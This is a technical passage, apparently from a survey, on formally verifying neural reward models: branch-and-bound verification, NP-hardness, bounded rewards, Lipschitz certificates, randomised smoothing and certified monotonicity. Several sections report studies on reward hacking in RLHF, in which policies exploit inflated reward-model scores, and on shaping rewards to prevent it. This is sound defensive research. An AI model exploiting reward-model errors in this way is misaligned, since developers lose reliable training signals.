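The encoding needs limits on each ReLU's input in advance, and loose limits make it much less useful. If the only known limits on a and b were −10 and 10, the line would be (x + 10)/2 and the first answer would be 16 instead of 2.5. The tool MIPVerify therefore starts with interval limits, which take little computation, and calculates tighter ones only where they could help. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that finite limits are guaranteed in general only if the property restricts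 every input to a finite range. A box of embeddings meets that condition.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into parts, computes bounds for each part, and keeps splitting any part that the bounds don't settle. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that several earlier verifiers are special cases of this method. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe Reluplex as branch and bound that splits on ReLUs and computes bounds after dropping some of the ReLU constraints.

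To prove that a score never exceeds a limit, the verifier uses an approximation, such as the linear one, to compute an upper bound on the score for each part of the input region. It can discard any part whose bound is no higher than the limit. The verifier also runs the network on particular inputs. If one of them scores above the limit, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.

In the running example, the bound for the whole square is 2.5, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on the sign of b, the input to the second ReLU:

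```
b ≥ 0:   q = b exactly     r ≤ (h − v + 1) + (h + v − 1) = 2h     ≤ 2
b ≤ 0:   q = 0 exactly     r ≤ h − v + 1                          ≤ 2
```

This proves the property with two cases instead of four. The verifier did not need to split on a, because the approximation of the first ReLU was good enough in both halves.

Splitting on a first takes longer:

```
a ≤ 0:              r = q                                         ≤ 1
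a ≥ 0:              r ≤ 2(h − v) + (h + v)/2 = 2.5h − 1.5v        ≤ 2.5
a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0:    r = 3h − v − 1                                ≤ 2
a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0:    r = 2(h − v)                                  ≤ 2
```

The second line does not settle its half, so the verifier has to split again and ends up with three cases. One extra case hardly matters here, but in a large network poor choices multiply the number of cases. One strategy that Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the best. Since the excess in the example comes entirely from q, a good estimate would rank b first.

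A verifier can also split the inputs, such as by cutting the square in half at h = 0.5. This would never finish for the property r ≤ 2, however small the pieces. The piece containing (1, 0) always includes points on both sides of b = 0, so its linear bound stays slightly above 2. With squares of side 0.01, the bound for that piece is 2.005, which proves r ≤ 2.01 but not r ≤ 2. Splitting inputs also becomes impractical when there are many of them, as there are for a reward model's head. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) report that splitting on ReLUs let them handle image networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed.

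Today's leading verifiers run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. The 2026 competition results reported by Ladner and colleagues show how much this approach has improved verification since Reluplex. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Two researchers built one of these tools, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second overall.

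The competition also gives a rough idea of how much the splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without ever splitting. This is how it compared with α,β-CROWN on the 3,373 problems in the main track:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
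| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

The simple tool found 85% as many counterexamples as the other tool but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting may explain part of the gap in proofs, because a proof has to cover every part of the input set, while one bad input is enough for a counterexample. The tools also differ in other ways.

### From scores back to inputs

Some methods run in the opposite direction. They start from a set of outputs and compute which inputs produce them, a set called the preimage. Suppose a developer wants to know which responses in the running example score above 1.5. With a ≤ 0 the score never exceeds 1, which leaves two cases:

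```
a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0:    3h − v − 1 > 1.5,   so 3h − v > 2.5
a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0:    2(h − v) > 1.5,     so h − v > 0.75
```

Together these describe a four-sided region around (1, 0) that covers about 4.7% of the square. Every response in it has h above 0.75 and v below 0.5. A developer can derive several properties from this result, such as "no response with v ≥ 0.5 scores above 1.5". Computing an exact preimage requires the same case distinctions as before, so the work can also grow exponentially. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe faster methods that compute an approximate region, guaranteed either to contain the preimage or to lie inside it.

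### Why verification is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all of them. The best-known is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Here is an example from Sälzer and Lange, with the variables renumbered:

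(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

To turn this into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one ReLU that outputs 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it isn't:

```
c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
c₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
c₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)
```

For example, c₂ equals 1 only if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the one combination that makes the second clause false.

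The inputs could also be fractions, which don't stand for true or false. For each input, the network therefore includes a pair of ReLUs:

dᵢ = ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)

This is the distance from xᵢ to ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The network's output is

y = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ − c₁ − c₂ − c₃

The output can't exceed 2, and it equals 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. Setting X₂ and X₃ to true and the others to false gives y = 2, so the formula has a solution. If X₂ alone is true, the third clause fails and y = 1. If every input is ½, then y = 0.

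A verifier that can decide whether y < 2 for all inputs can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. Even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, like the running example, checking a simple upper limit on the score can be as hard as 3-SAT.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the verification competition uses this construction on 100 random formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, half of which have solutions. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v ReLUs, or 11 for the formula above. Each network has two outputs, one for the clauses and one for the requirement that inputs be 0 or 1. A solution exists if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Because the correct answers are known, the benchmark can also expose mistakes in the verifiers.

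Katz and colleagues published a version of this proof when they introduced Reluplex, but it had gaps. The part of their network meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired that part with a term based on the distance from ½.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking a counterexample by running the network on it, but hadn't shown that some counterexample can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange start instead from a list of which ReLUs are on and off, which leaves only one linear program to solve.

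### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

No complete verifier can be fast on all ReLU networks unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which few computer scientists believe. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

But the result concerns the worst case, and the proof relies on networks built to encode logical puzzles. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have up to 2^300 cases each, yet current tools settle their properties within two minutes. The result also leaves room for incomplete methods such as linear bounds, which are always quick to compute. If the bounds prove the property, the verifier doesn't have to compute the exact maximum.

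Some restrictions make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem. Having few inputs also helps. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 300 lines cut the input square into at most 45,151 pieces. A reward model's head typically receives thousands of features, so its developers can't rely on having few inputs.

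### What makes a particular instance hard

A verifier only needs to split a ReLU if its input can be positive for some points in the input set and negative for others. Such a ReLU is called unstable. If the input always has the same sign, the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can replace it exactly with either its input or 0.

Over the whole square, both ReLUs in the running example are unstable. But in the box from the earlier local property, within 0.05 of (0.5, 0.1), a lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and b lies between −0.5 and −0.3. Both ReLUs are therefore stable there and r equals 2(h − v), so a verifier can bound r without splitting. The ReLUs become unstable only when the box extends more than 0.2 from its center in each direction.

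The ACAS Xu experiments show how quickly the cost can rise as the input set grows. Katz and colleagues took five inputs to one network and asked whether its advice stayed the same for every input within a distance δ. For one of them, Reluplex proved that it did at all five distances:

| Distance δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

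A distance ten times as large took more than 2,000 times as long. Refuting a property can be much quicker. For another input, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove the property at a distance of 0.025, but found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds. The difficulty of proving properties over larger distances may explain why Casadio and colleagues could verify so few of their larger sentence boxes.

The number of unstable ReLUs depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, but it has two unstable ReLUs if x can have either sign. A tool called Relusplitter creates harder test problems by rewriting a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the output stays the same for every input. A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Kuper and colleagues found that their solver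 generally performed better on networks with many narrow layers than on those with a few wide ones, and they suggest that developers consider verification when choosing a design.

For reward models, the number of cases also depends on the property. Checking monotonicity or a ranking requires a second copy of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The running example would then have four ReLUs and up to 16 cases, and a network with 300 ReLUs would have up to 2^600 cases. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a two-copy property, that similar inputs get similar scores across the whole input space, and succeeded only for small networks.

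## Bounds on the reward and on how fast it changes

A proof that similar inputs get similar scores limits how fast the score changes as the input changes. People often confuse this guarantee with a limit on the score itself, or with a proof that one particular score or comparison is stable under small changes to the input.

| Guarantee | Formula | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the score | a ≤ r(x) ≤ b for every x | 0 ≤ r ≤ 2 |
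| Limit on the rate of change | r(x) − r(x′) ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair | L = √10, about 3.16 |
| Stability near one input | the decision at x also holds at every x′ within ε of x | r stays below 1.5 within 0.22 of (0.5, 0.1) |

In the table, ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the bound holds for every pair.

A model that scores 1 when v is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise has a bounded score, which is constant near v = 0.2. But the score has no global Lipschitz constant, because a step across v = 0.5 changes it by 1 however short the step is.

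### Limiting the score by construction

A limit on the score doesn't require a verifier. The developer can add one operation after the head, either of these:

```
clipped score = min(max(r, 0), 1)
sigmoid score = σ(r − r_ref)
```

where r_ref is the score of some reference response. Whatever the transformer computes, the result lies between 0 and 1. The proof takes one line and covers every possible text, for a model of any size.

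But the limit doesn't fix a bad ranking. With r_ref = 0, the sigmoid turns the running example's four scores of 2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.88, 0.65, 0.69 and 0.69. The order is the same, so the violation of severity 1 still outscores the violation of severity 0.8. Clipping at 1 changes only the top score. Clipping at 0.5 would make all four scores equal, which would leave the policy nothing to learn from.

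What the limit does provide is a cap on the payoff from an error. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every score lies between 0 and B, the exponential is at most e^(B/β) and Z is at least 1, so no response can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was. With B = 1 and β = 1, an exploit that the reference policy writes once in a million responses would appear at most 2.7 times in a million. With β = 0.005 the factor is about 10^87, which is no protection at all. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove a matching result for the KL divergence, which is at most of order B/β.

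Other theorems also assume bounded scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) relates the gap in expected reward between two trained policies to the distance between the reward models used to train them, measured on the base model's responses. To use this as a safety guarantee, a developer would need to know the distance between the learned reward model and the true reward, which nobody can compute.

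### Experiments with bounded rewards

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of transforming a score before training on it. Their reward model, built on Gemma2-2B, picked the preferred response in about 70% of held-out comparisons. They trained each policy against it for one pass over roughly 33,000 examples using PPO, an algorithm that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Their method, PAR, averages the sigmoid score over ten reference responses. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained policy's responses with those of the starting model.

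| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | none | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | both, but they move | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid score | upper only | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 1,207 |

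Clipping did as badly as having no limit, probably because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise as the policy finds responses with inflated scores. Fixed ceilings worked better. In separate runs of two passes, a lower ceiling on the raw score reduced the reward-model score but raised the win rate.

The cap on probabilities can't explain PAR's success, because β was 0.005 in these experiments. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. Their later experiments fit this explanation. Under PPO, the win rate of a Gemma2-9B policy fell to zero with raw scores, while training stayed stable with PAR. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR ended at about 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than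 PAR, at 84% against 81%.

GRPO also divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the sigmoid's squeezing. In the running example, the policy would learn almost the same thing from the raw scores as from the sigmoid scores, because the four responses get +1.71, −0.81, −0.45 and −0.45 with the raw scores and +1.70, −0.89, −0.40 and −0.40 with the sigmoid scores.

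Wang and colleagues tested caps on the reward without any training, using ARGS, a method in which a reward model helps choose each token of a response. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4 compared 300 of them with responses written without the reward model. When the reward model had a strong influence and no cap, it gave the responses higher scores on average, but fewer than 40% of them won or tied in GPT-4's comparisons. Capping the reward at 5 per token gave lower scores but better responses. With a cap of 2, they saw no reward hacking at any strength of influence they tried.

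Wang and colleagues also argue that capping the reward is not enough, because the scores within the cap matter. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and β = 1. A reward of 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one raises the neutral answer's share to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. Both pairs rank the answers the same way and stay between 0 and 3.

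They prove that if the scores equal the user's true utilities, the best reward between 0 and B is a step function, which for each prompt gives B to every response above some threshold and 0 to every response below it. This reward has no Lipschitz constant as a function of the original score, so a small error in a score near the threshold can change the reward by B. Their practical version replaces the step with a sigmoid, partly because the step did poorly when B was large.

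### The Lipschitz bound as a product of layer norms

Limiting the rate of change takes more work than limiting the score. The usual method finds a constant for each layer and multiplies them. If layer f₁ stretches distances by at most L₁ and layer f₂ by at most L₂, then

‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f₁(x) − f₁(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖

Multiplying by a matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. Adding a constant leaves distances alone, and a ReLU never increases them. For a network with K matrices and ReLUs in between, this gives

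L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

In the running example, the rows of the first matrix are (1, −1) and (1, 1). They are at right angles and both have length √2, so the matrix stretches every input by a factor of √2. The head's weights, 2 and 1, have norm √5, so the product of the two norms is √2 · √5 = √10. This is also the true Lipschitz constant, because r = 3h − v − 1 when both ReLUs are on, and its gradient (3, −1) has length √10.

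This exact match is easily lost. Rewriting the second term of r as 10·ReLU(0.1h + 0.1v − 0.1) leaves the function unchanged, but it gives the rows different lengths and raises the bound to √2 · √104, or 14.4. The first layer now stretches one direction much more than the other, while the head puts most of its weight on the direction that is stretched less. The bound multiplies the largest stretch of the first layer by the largest stretch of the head, even though no single change in the input can produce both.

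Once L is known, proving stability near an input takes one run of the network. The score at (0.5, 0.1) is 0.8, so it can't reach 1.5 within a distance of (1.5 − 0.8)/√10 ≈ 0.22. When comparing two responses, both can move, so the radius is half as large for the same margin. The response at (1, 0) leads the one at (0.5, 0.1) by 1.2 points and will stay ahead if each moves less than 1.2/(2√10) ≈ 0.19.

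The radii depend only on the ratio of the margin to L, so dividing every score by √10 would reduce L to 1 without changing either radius. A large margin alone is not evidence of stability, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show in *Lipschitz Thinking* with two image classifiers. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on one image, but that margin disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. These radii assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network run with rounding is not a Lipschitz function.

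### Deep networks and attention

The looseness of the bound multiplies with depth. The earlier expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its exact Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of norms gives √2 · √2 = 2 because it does not account for the two ReLUs never being active together. If a network chains 80 copies of this expression, its output is still x, but the bound is 2^80, or about 10^24. Tighter methods exist, but computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ordinary ReLU networks.

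Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy a transformer loses when its bound is kept small. They modified the transformer so that it had a finite Lipschitz constant, then limited the norms of its weight matrices throughout training. At 145 million parameters, a model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound grow to 10^264. For a reward model, a bound of that size would prove that two scores differ by less than a point only if the inputs were within 10^−264 of each other.

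The modified model's internal values were far smaller than its bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Limiting the norms can also make a model more robust. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they altered the images to fool it.

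They had to modify the transformer because of self-attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the standard dot-product version has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their argument works even when each token is a single number. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the tokens:

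outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to e^(xᵢ · xⱼ)

Suppose three tokens have values 0, t and −t. The token at 0 weights all three equally, so its output is 0. If its value changes slightly, the weights shift towards t or −t, and the output changes at a rate of 1/3 plus the variance of the three values, which is 2t²/3. The rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so no fixed L bounds it for every t.

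Real text can't make t arbitrarily large, because a vocabulary is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore doesn't consider the missing constant a major obstacle in practice. Self-attention does have a Lipschitz constant on inputs of limited size, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that it grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens. A transformer reward model thus has a Lipschitz constant on real text, but a useful upper bound is harder to get, because the bounds for dozens of layers multiply. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound to billions of parameters, but these networks don't use attention.

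### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the majority decision. For a decision with two outcomes, such as whether a score is below a limit, suppose the majority outcome has probability p. Then no change to the input smaller than

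R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.99 gives 2.33. R is the certified radius.

In the running example, take the input (0.5, 0.1), the decision "the score is below 1.5", and noise with s = 0.1. About 99.3% of the noisy inputs score below 1.5, so R is about 0.25, slightly larger than the 0.22 from the Lipschitz constant. But the radius applies to the majority decision, not to a single run of r. For a large network, p has to be estimated from samples, so the result holds only with a stated level of confidence.

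The method works because averaging a function over noise limits how fast it can change. If a function has values between 0 and 1 and f̂ is its average under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(f̂) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, as Brau and colleagues explain. Since Φ has a slope of at most 0.4, f̂ has a constant of at most 0.4/s. A reward model of any size meets the condition if it has a sigmoid output. Averaging its score over noisy inputs with s = 0.1 therefore gives a reward that changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, even if the model is a transformer whose product bound is too large to be useful. The drawbacks are that every score takes many runs of the model, and that the model may score noisy embeddings badly.

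*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that generate text from images and prompts, using a classifier that labels each response harmful or harmless. Its certificates cover changes to the image but not to the text. Ono and colleagues apply the idea of a certified radius to changes in a reward model's head.

### What a radius means for text

For a text model, the Gaussian noise is added to the embeddings, since it can't be added to words, and the radius is a distance between embeddings. Whether the radius covers any other text depends on how far apart the words' embeddings are. If each replacement moves a token's embedding by a distance d, replacing k tokens moves the whole input by √k · d, so a radius R covers at most (R/d)² replacements. With d = 1, a radius of 0.25 covers none, and a radius of 3 covers nine.

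A larger radius isn't always better, because of the embedding gap. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may have similar embeddings and fall within the same radius, but one could be good advice and the other dangerous.

Brau and colleagues describe work that instead measures distance in edits to the text, so a certificate covers every text within a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. This makes clear which texts the proof covers, but those texts can still differ in meaning, since deleting "not" from a safety warning takes only one edit.

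### A constant reward model

A reward model that gives every response a score of 1 satisfies any bounds that include 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and has an unlimited radius for the decision "the score is below 1.5". But it is useless for training a policy because it scores all responses the same. Its Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 on every comparison, the same as guessing.

A certificate for a comparison does exclude this model, because it needs a margin and the constant model has none. Requiring a margin also sets a minimum for L. If two responses are a distance d apart and their scores should differ by m, then

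L ≥ m / d

For example, to predict that 88% of annotators will prefer one response, the model must score it 2 points higher than the other. If the two embeddings are 0.1 apart, L must be at least 20. If a developer forces L below 20 to make the model more stable, the model cannot score that pair correctly.

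## Monotonicity in chosen features

A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast a score can change, but not in which direction. A reward model could satisfy the limit and still give every worse violation a slightly higher score. A developer can rule this out by requiring the score to be monotone in severity, so that raising the severity never raises the score.

To state this precisely, separate the input into the chosen features v and everything else, u. The score is monotone decreasing in v if

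r(u, v′) ≤ r(u, v) for every u and every v ≤ v′

The inequality allows ties, so a constant reward model satisfies it. It also holds u fixed, so it compares only inputs that are identical except in the chosen features.

With several chosen features, v ≤ v′ means that none of them is lower in v′. Suppose v₁ is the severity of privacy violations and v₂ the severity of dangerous advice. Raising each one separately from a given response is not a sufficient check, as this score shows:

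r = 3·ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) − v₁ − v₂

If a response is clean, raising either severity from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 0 to −1, but raising both to 1 increases it to 1. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, found the same fault in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting reoffending. For one person in the data, the risk score moved in the right direction when each of four features changed alone, but in the wrong direction under a combined change. This happened even though training had penalised slopes with the wrong sign.

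### Comparing two inputs or checking a slope

One way to verify monotonicity is to apply its definition directly to two copies of the network, as in the VNN-LIB query for the running example. Roy and colleagues expect that sharing bounds between the copies will make solvers much more efficient.

The other way needs only one copy and looks at the partial derivative, which is the slope of the score as v changes while u stays fixed:

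∂r/∂v ≤ 0 wherever the slope exists

A ReLU network may have no defined slope at points where a ReLU switches on or off. This doesn't affect monotonicity, because the score is continuous at those points.

On a box, the two versions are equivalent. If the slope is never positive, moving in a straight line from v to v′ can't raise the score. If the slope is positive somewhere, two nearby points there form a counterexample. The equivalence can fail if the input set has gaps. For instance, if the set contains only v ≤ 0.1 and v ≥ 0.8, the slope could be never positive within either part while the score rises across the gap.

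In the running example, the first ReLU contributes −2 to the slope when it is on, and the second contributes +1.

| Region | Slope in v |
|---|---|
| v below h, h + v below 1 | −2 |
| v below h, h + v above 1 | −1 |
| v above h, h + v below 1 | 0 |
| v above h, h + v above 1 | +1 |

The property fails in the bottom row's region, a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) that covers a quarter of the square. At h = 0.8, the score rises with slope +1, from 0.6 to 0.8, as v goes from 0.8 to 1. The largest rise is at h = 0.5, where the score goes from 0 to 0.5 as v goes from 0.5 to 1.

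The slope version has at most 4 cases to check here, compared with 16 for two copies. But VNN-LIB 2.0 can't express slopes, so the slope version needs a special encoding. The two-copy version also lets a developer tolerate small faults, for example by requiring r(u, v′) ≤ r(u, v) + 0.1. A slope check can't distinguish a tiny rise from a large one if they are equally steep.

### A proof on part of the square

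The property does hold on the box where h is at least 0.5 and v is at most 0.5. There v never exceeds h, so the first ReLU always outputs h − v. For any v ≤ v′ in the box,

```
r(h, v′) − r(h, v) = −2(v′ − v) + ReLU(h + v′ − 1) − ReLU(h + v − 1)
                   ≤ −2(v′ − v) + (v′ − v)
                   = −(v′ − v)
                   ≤ 0
```

The second line follows because a ReLU's output never rises by more than its input. The proof doesn't need to be split into cases, even though the second ReLU is on in part of the box and off in the rest. However, the proof doesn't cover any violation with a severity above 0.5, where a developer most needs the guarantee.

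### Training first and checking afterwards

Liu and colleagues wanted to train an ordinary network and prove afterwards that it was monotone. If a network has one hidden layer, its slope is a sum over the ReLUs:

∂r/∂v = Σᵢ zᵢ · aᵢ · wᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if ReLU i is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢ is the weight from v to that ReLU, and aᵢ is the ReLU's weight in the head. In the running example, this is −2z₁ + z₂. A mixed-integer solver treats each zᵢ as a switch and searches for the largest slope over all inputs. Any upper bound of 0 or less proves the property.

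The encoding can cause false alarms. At the point (0.5, 0.5), a corner of the box in the last proof, both ReLU inputs are exactly 0, and the constraints then allow each switch to take either value. The solver could set z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 and report a slope of +1, which occurs nowhere inside the box. A solver that first proves that h − v can't be negative in the box will fix z₁ at 1 and find a maximum slope of −1. The encoding is still sound because it never excludes a real violation.

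Their full procedure alternates between training and checking:

1. Train the network with an added penalty on wrong-signed slopes, measured at 1,024 random inputs per step.
2. Run the solver.
3. If the check fails, multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.

The penalty needed a small constant, because without it the worst slope always ended up slightly on the wrong side of zero.

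They tried the method on four datasets and compared it with two designs that have monotonicity built in: the same network with non-negative weights, and a deep lattice network. The figures are accuracies, except for the blog data, where they are prediction errors and lower is better.

| Dataset | Inputs | Monotone inputs | Parameters, certified network | Certified | Non-negative weights | Deep lattice |
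|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 | 4 | 23,112 | 68.8% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Loan defaults | 28 | 5 | 8,502 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4 and an image | 2 | 12,792 | 66.3% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Blog comments | 276 | 8 | 8,492 | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.161 |

The certified networks did best on all four datasets, but not by much. On the X-rays, their lead of 1.6 points over networks with non-negative weights was no larger than the variation between runs.

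With 100 ReLUs in the first layer, the check took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 switches, so they split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and checked each block separately. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotone even if some of its blocks are not, so they trained every block to be monotone.

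A reward model could copy the structure of the X-ray network. There, a large image network, ResNet-18, turns the picture into features, and a small network combines these with facts such as the patient's age. The small network's output must not fall as age rises, whatever the image features are. A reward model's head could receive the transformer's features φ and a separate severity score v. Proving that the head is monotone in v for every φ in a box would not require analyzing the transformer.

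### Monotonicity in the 2026 competition

Networks trained without such a penalty may be far from monotone. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Monotonic ACAS Xu, with 50 properties of 31 aircraft collision-avoidance networks and about 100 seconds for each property. Ladner and colleagues report that no tool proved any of the properties. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, and a fifth found them for 47.

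This doesn't necessarily make the networks unsafe. The organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so their report doesn't explain why the outputs should be monotone. On the same family of networks, Reluplex had already found counterexamples to one requirement that the system's designers didn't need. Because none of the 50 properties is true, the benchmark can't be used to test how well tools prove monotonicity.

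Another benchmark, NN4Sys, has 194 properties of networks for databases and video streaming, including monotonicity properties and limits on prediction errors. α,β-CROWN proved all 194, so current tools can prove monotonicity for some practical networks when it holds.

### Building monotonicity into the network

A developer can also choose a design that is monotone no matter what weights it learns. The proof is then short, covers the whole input space, and doesn't get harder as the network grows.

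The simplest such design restricts the signs of the weights. Weights from v into the first layer must be zero or negative, and all weights in later layers must be zero or positive. First-layer weights on other inputs can have any sign. Raising v then can't raise any value in the first layer, and because ReLUs and non-negative weights preserve this property, it can't raise the output either. The running example breaks the rule because the weight from v to its second ReLU is +1. Changing that weight to 0 gives r = 2·ReLU(h − v), which is monotone.

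The drawback is that a ReLU network of this kind is always convex, so its score halfway between two inputs can't exceed the average of their scores. Suppose a developer wants scores of 1 for a clean response (v = 0), 1 for a minor violation (v = 0.5), and 0 for the worst violation (v = 1), with everything else equal. Convexity limits the score at v = 0.5 to at most 0.5. The score can't fall faster for severe violations than for mild ones, though most developers would want it to.

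Adding units of the form −ReLU(−z) solves this problem. Like a ReLU, such a unit never decreases as z increases, but it is concave instead of convex. The developer could then use 1 − 2·ReLU(v − 0.5), which gives exactly the desired scores.

Sign restrictions also exclude many networks that are monotone anyway. In four of their certified networks, Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights along every path from a monotone input to the output. The product had the wrong sign for between 28% and 43% of the paths, but other paths always outweighed them. In the running example, a contribution of −2 likewise outweighs one of +1 on the box from the earlier proof.

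Lattice networks take a different approach. A lattice stores a score at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. With h and v as inputs and a single cell, it computes

```
r = (1 − h)(1 − v)·r₀₀ + (1 − h)v·r₀₁ + h(1 − v)·r₁₀ + hv·r₁₁

∂r/∂v = (1 − h)·(r₀₁ − r₀₀) + h·(r₁₁ − r₁₀)
```

where r₀₁ is the stored score for h = 0 and v = 1, and so on. The slope is never positive as long as r₀₁ ≤ r₀₀ and r₁₁ ≤ r₁₀, so training only has to keep two pairs of numbers in order. The running example's scores at the corners are r₀₀ = 0, r₀₁ = 0, r₁₀ = 2 and r₁₁ = 1, which already satisfy both conditions. Interpolating between them gives r = h(2 − v). At h = 0.8, this falls from 0.96 to 0.8 as v goes from 0.8 to 1.

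The number of corners doubles with each feature, so a lattice over 20 features has more than a million. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices, but each small lattice can capture interactions among only a few features. In the comparisons above, deep lattice networks still had between 1.4 and 3.5 times as many parameters as the certified networks.

A third design takes a network g with a limited Lipschitz constant and subtracts a linear term:

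r(u, v) = g(u, v) − L·v

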